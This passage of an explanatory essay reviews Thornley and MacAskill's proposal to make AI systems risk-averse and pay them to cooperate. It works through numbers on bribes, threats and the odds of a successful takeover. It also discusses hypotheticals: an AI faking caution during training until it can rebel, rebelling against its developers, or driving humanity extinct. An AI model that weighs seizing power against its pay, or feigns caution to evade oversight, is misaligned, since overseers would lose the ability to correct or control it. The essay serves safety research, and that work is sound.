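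Their argument depends on a condition that is hard to meet: the AI must think that good work is more likely to be paid than bad work, and more likely to be paid than a rebellion is to succeed. If bad work would fool the reviewers 95% of the time, the AI has to be more than 95% sure that good work will be paid. Risk aversion makes the AI less interested in gaining the universe, but it doesn't help reviewers recognise bad work.

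### Bribes and threats

If developers can buy an AI's cooperation for a few hundred dollars, a criminal or another AI might try to outbid them. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. If it thinks the developers have a 51% chance of paying it $394 and a stranger has at most a 50% chance of paying, it will cooperate with the developers even if the stranger offers the whole universe.

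Threats are a more serious problem, because the CARA function has an upper limit but no lower limit, and it falls faster and faster as losses grow. An AI with α = 0.01 would pay $314 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is only $1. It would pay $619 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000. Each extra $100 of loss offsets a roughly 2.7-fold drop in the threat's probability, so a Pascal's mugger who failed with promises could succeed with threats.

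The danger is limited if the AI cares only about its own money and can't fall into debt, because it can't lose more than it has. But an AI that values resources for what they can achieve may consider some outcomes far worse than having none. Thornley and MacAskill imagine one that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of endless blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

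They don't discuss threats of this kind, but they do consider whether fear of catastrophe would make such an AI rebel. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, which a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels with even odds of success, a 10% chance of disaster remains. If it cooperates, the full 20% remains, but the AI is 51% sure of being paid and could use the money to soften the disaster. That leaves a 9.8% chance (49% of 20%) of a disaster it can do nothing about, slightly less than if it rebels, so it cooperates.

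The AI might still disobey an instruction that greatly increased a tiny risk of disaster, and an AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within limits. Designers could also add a floor to the utility function, but the AI's choices would then depend on its wealth, and avoiding that was one of the main reasons for choosing CARA.

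### Much more capable AI

Bostrom's point about certainty also applies to an AI strong enough to be nearly sure it could take over. If it puts its chance of taking over at 99.9% and the chance that people will pay it as promised at 99%, no payment will stop it. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and aim the proposal at earlier systems that still have a real chance of failing. They hope to pay those systems to reveal their goals and help make their successors safe.

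They also consider an AI that might seize power to make the future more predictable. A cooperative AI spends its pay on paperclips, but people's later decisions could change the total number of paperclips unpredictably. An AI that controlled the world could prevent this, but one whose rebellion failed would face the same uncertainty as one that cooperated. In an example where a takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, preventing a rebellion requires paying the AI enough for 392.95 paperclips if there is no such uncertainty, and never more than enough for 393.18 however much there is.

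It is less clear whether training would make a highly capable AI cautious. An AI that already wanted vast resources, and understood that it was being trained, could pretend to be cautious until it had a good chance to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their method would fail against such an AI. They hope to train caution early, before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend. They also point out that 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

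They also argue that it is easier to train an AI to be cautious than to have good values. A trainer can calculate the right answer to a gamble exactly, but nobody can reliably judge whether an AI has followed the spirit of its instructions across millions of lines of code. Many different degrees of caution would be enough, and caution could still help if the AI's other goals were wrong. These are good reasons to expect training to work on the gambles developers can offer, but no safe experiment can directly test whether the caution would survive a real chance of taking over.
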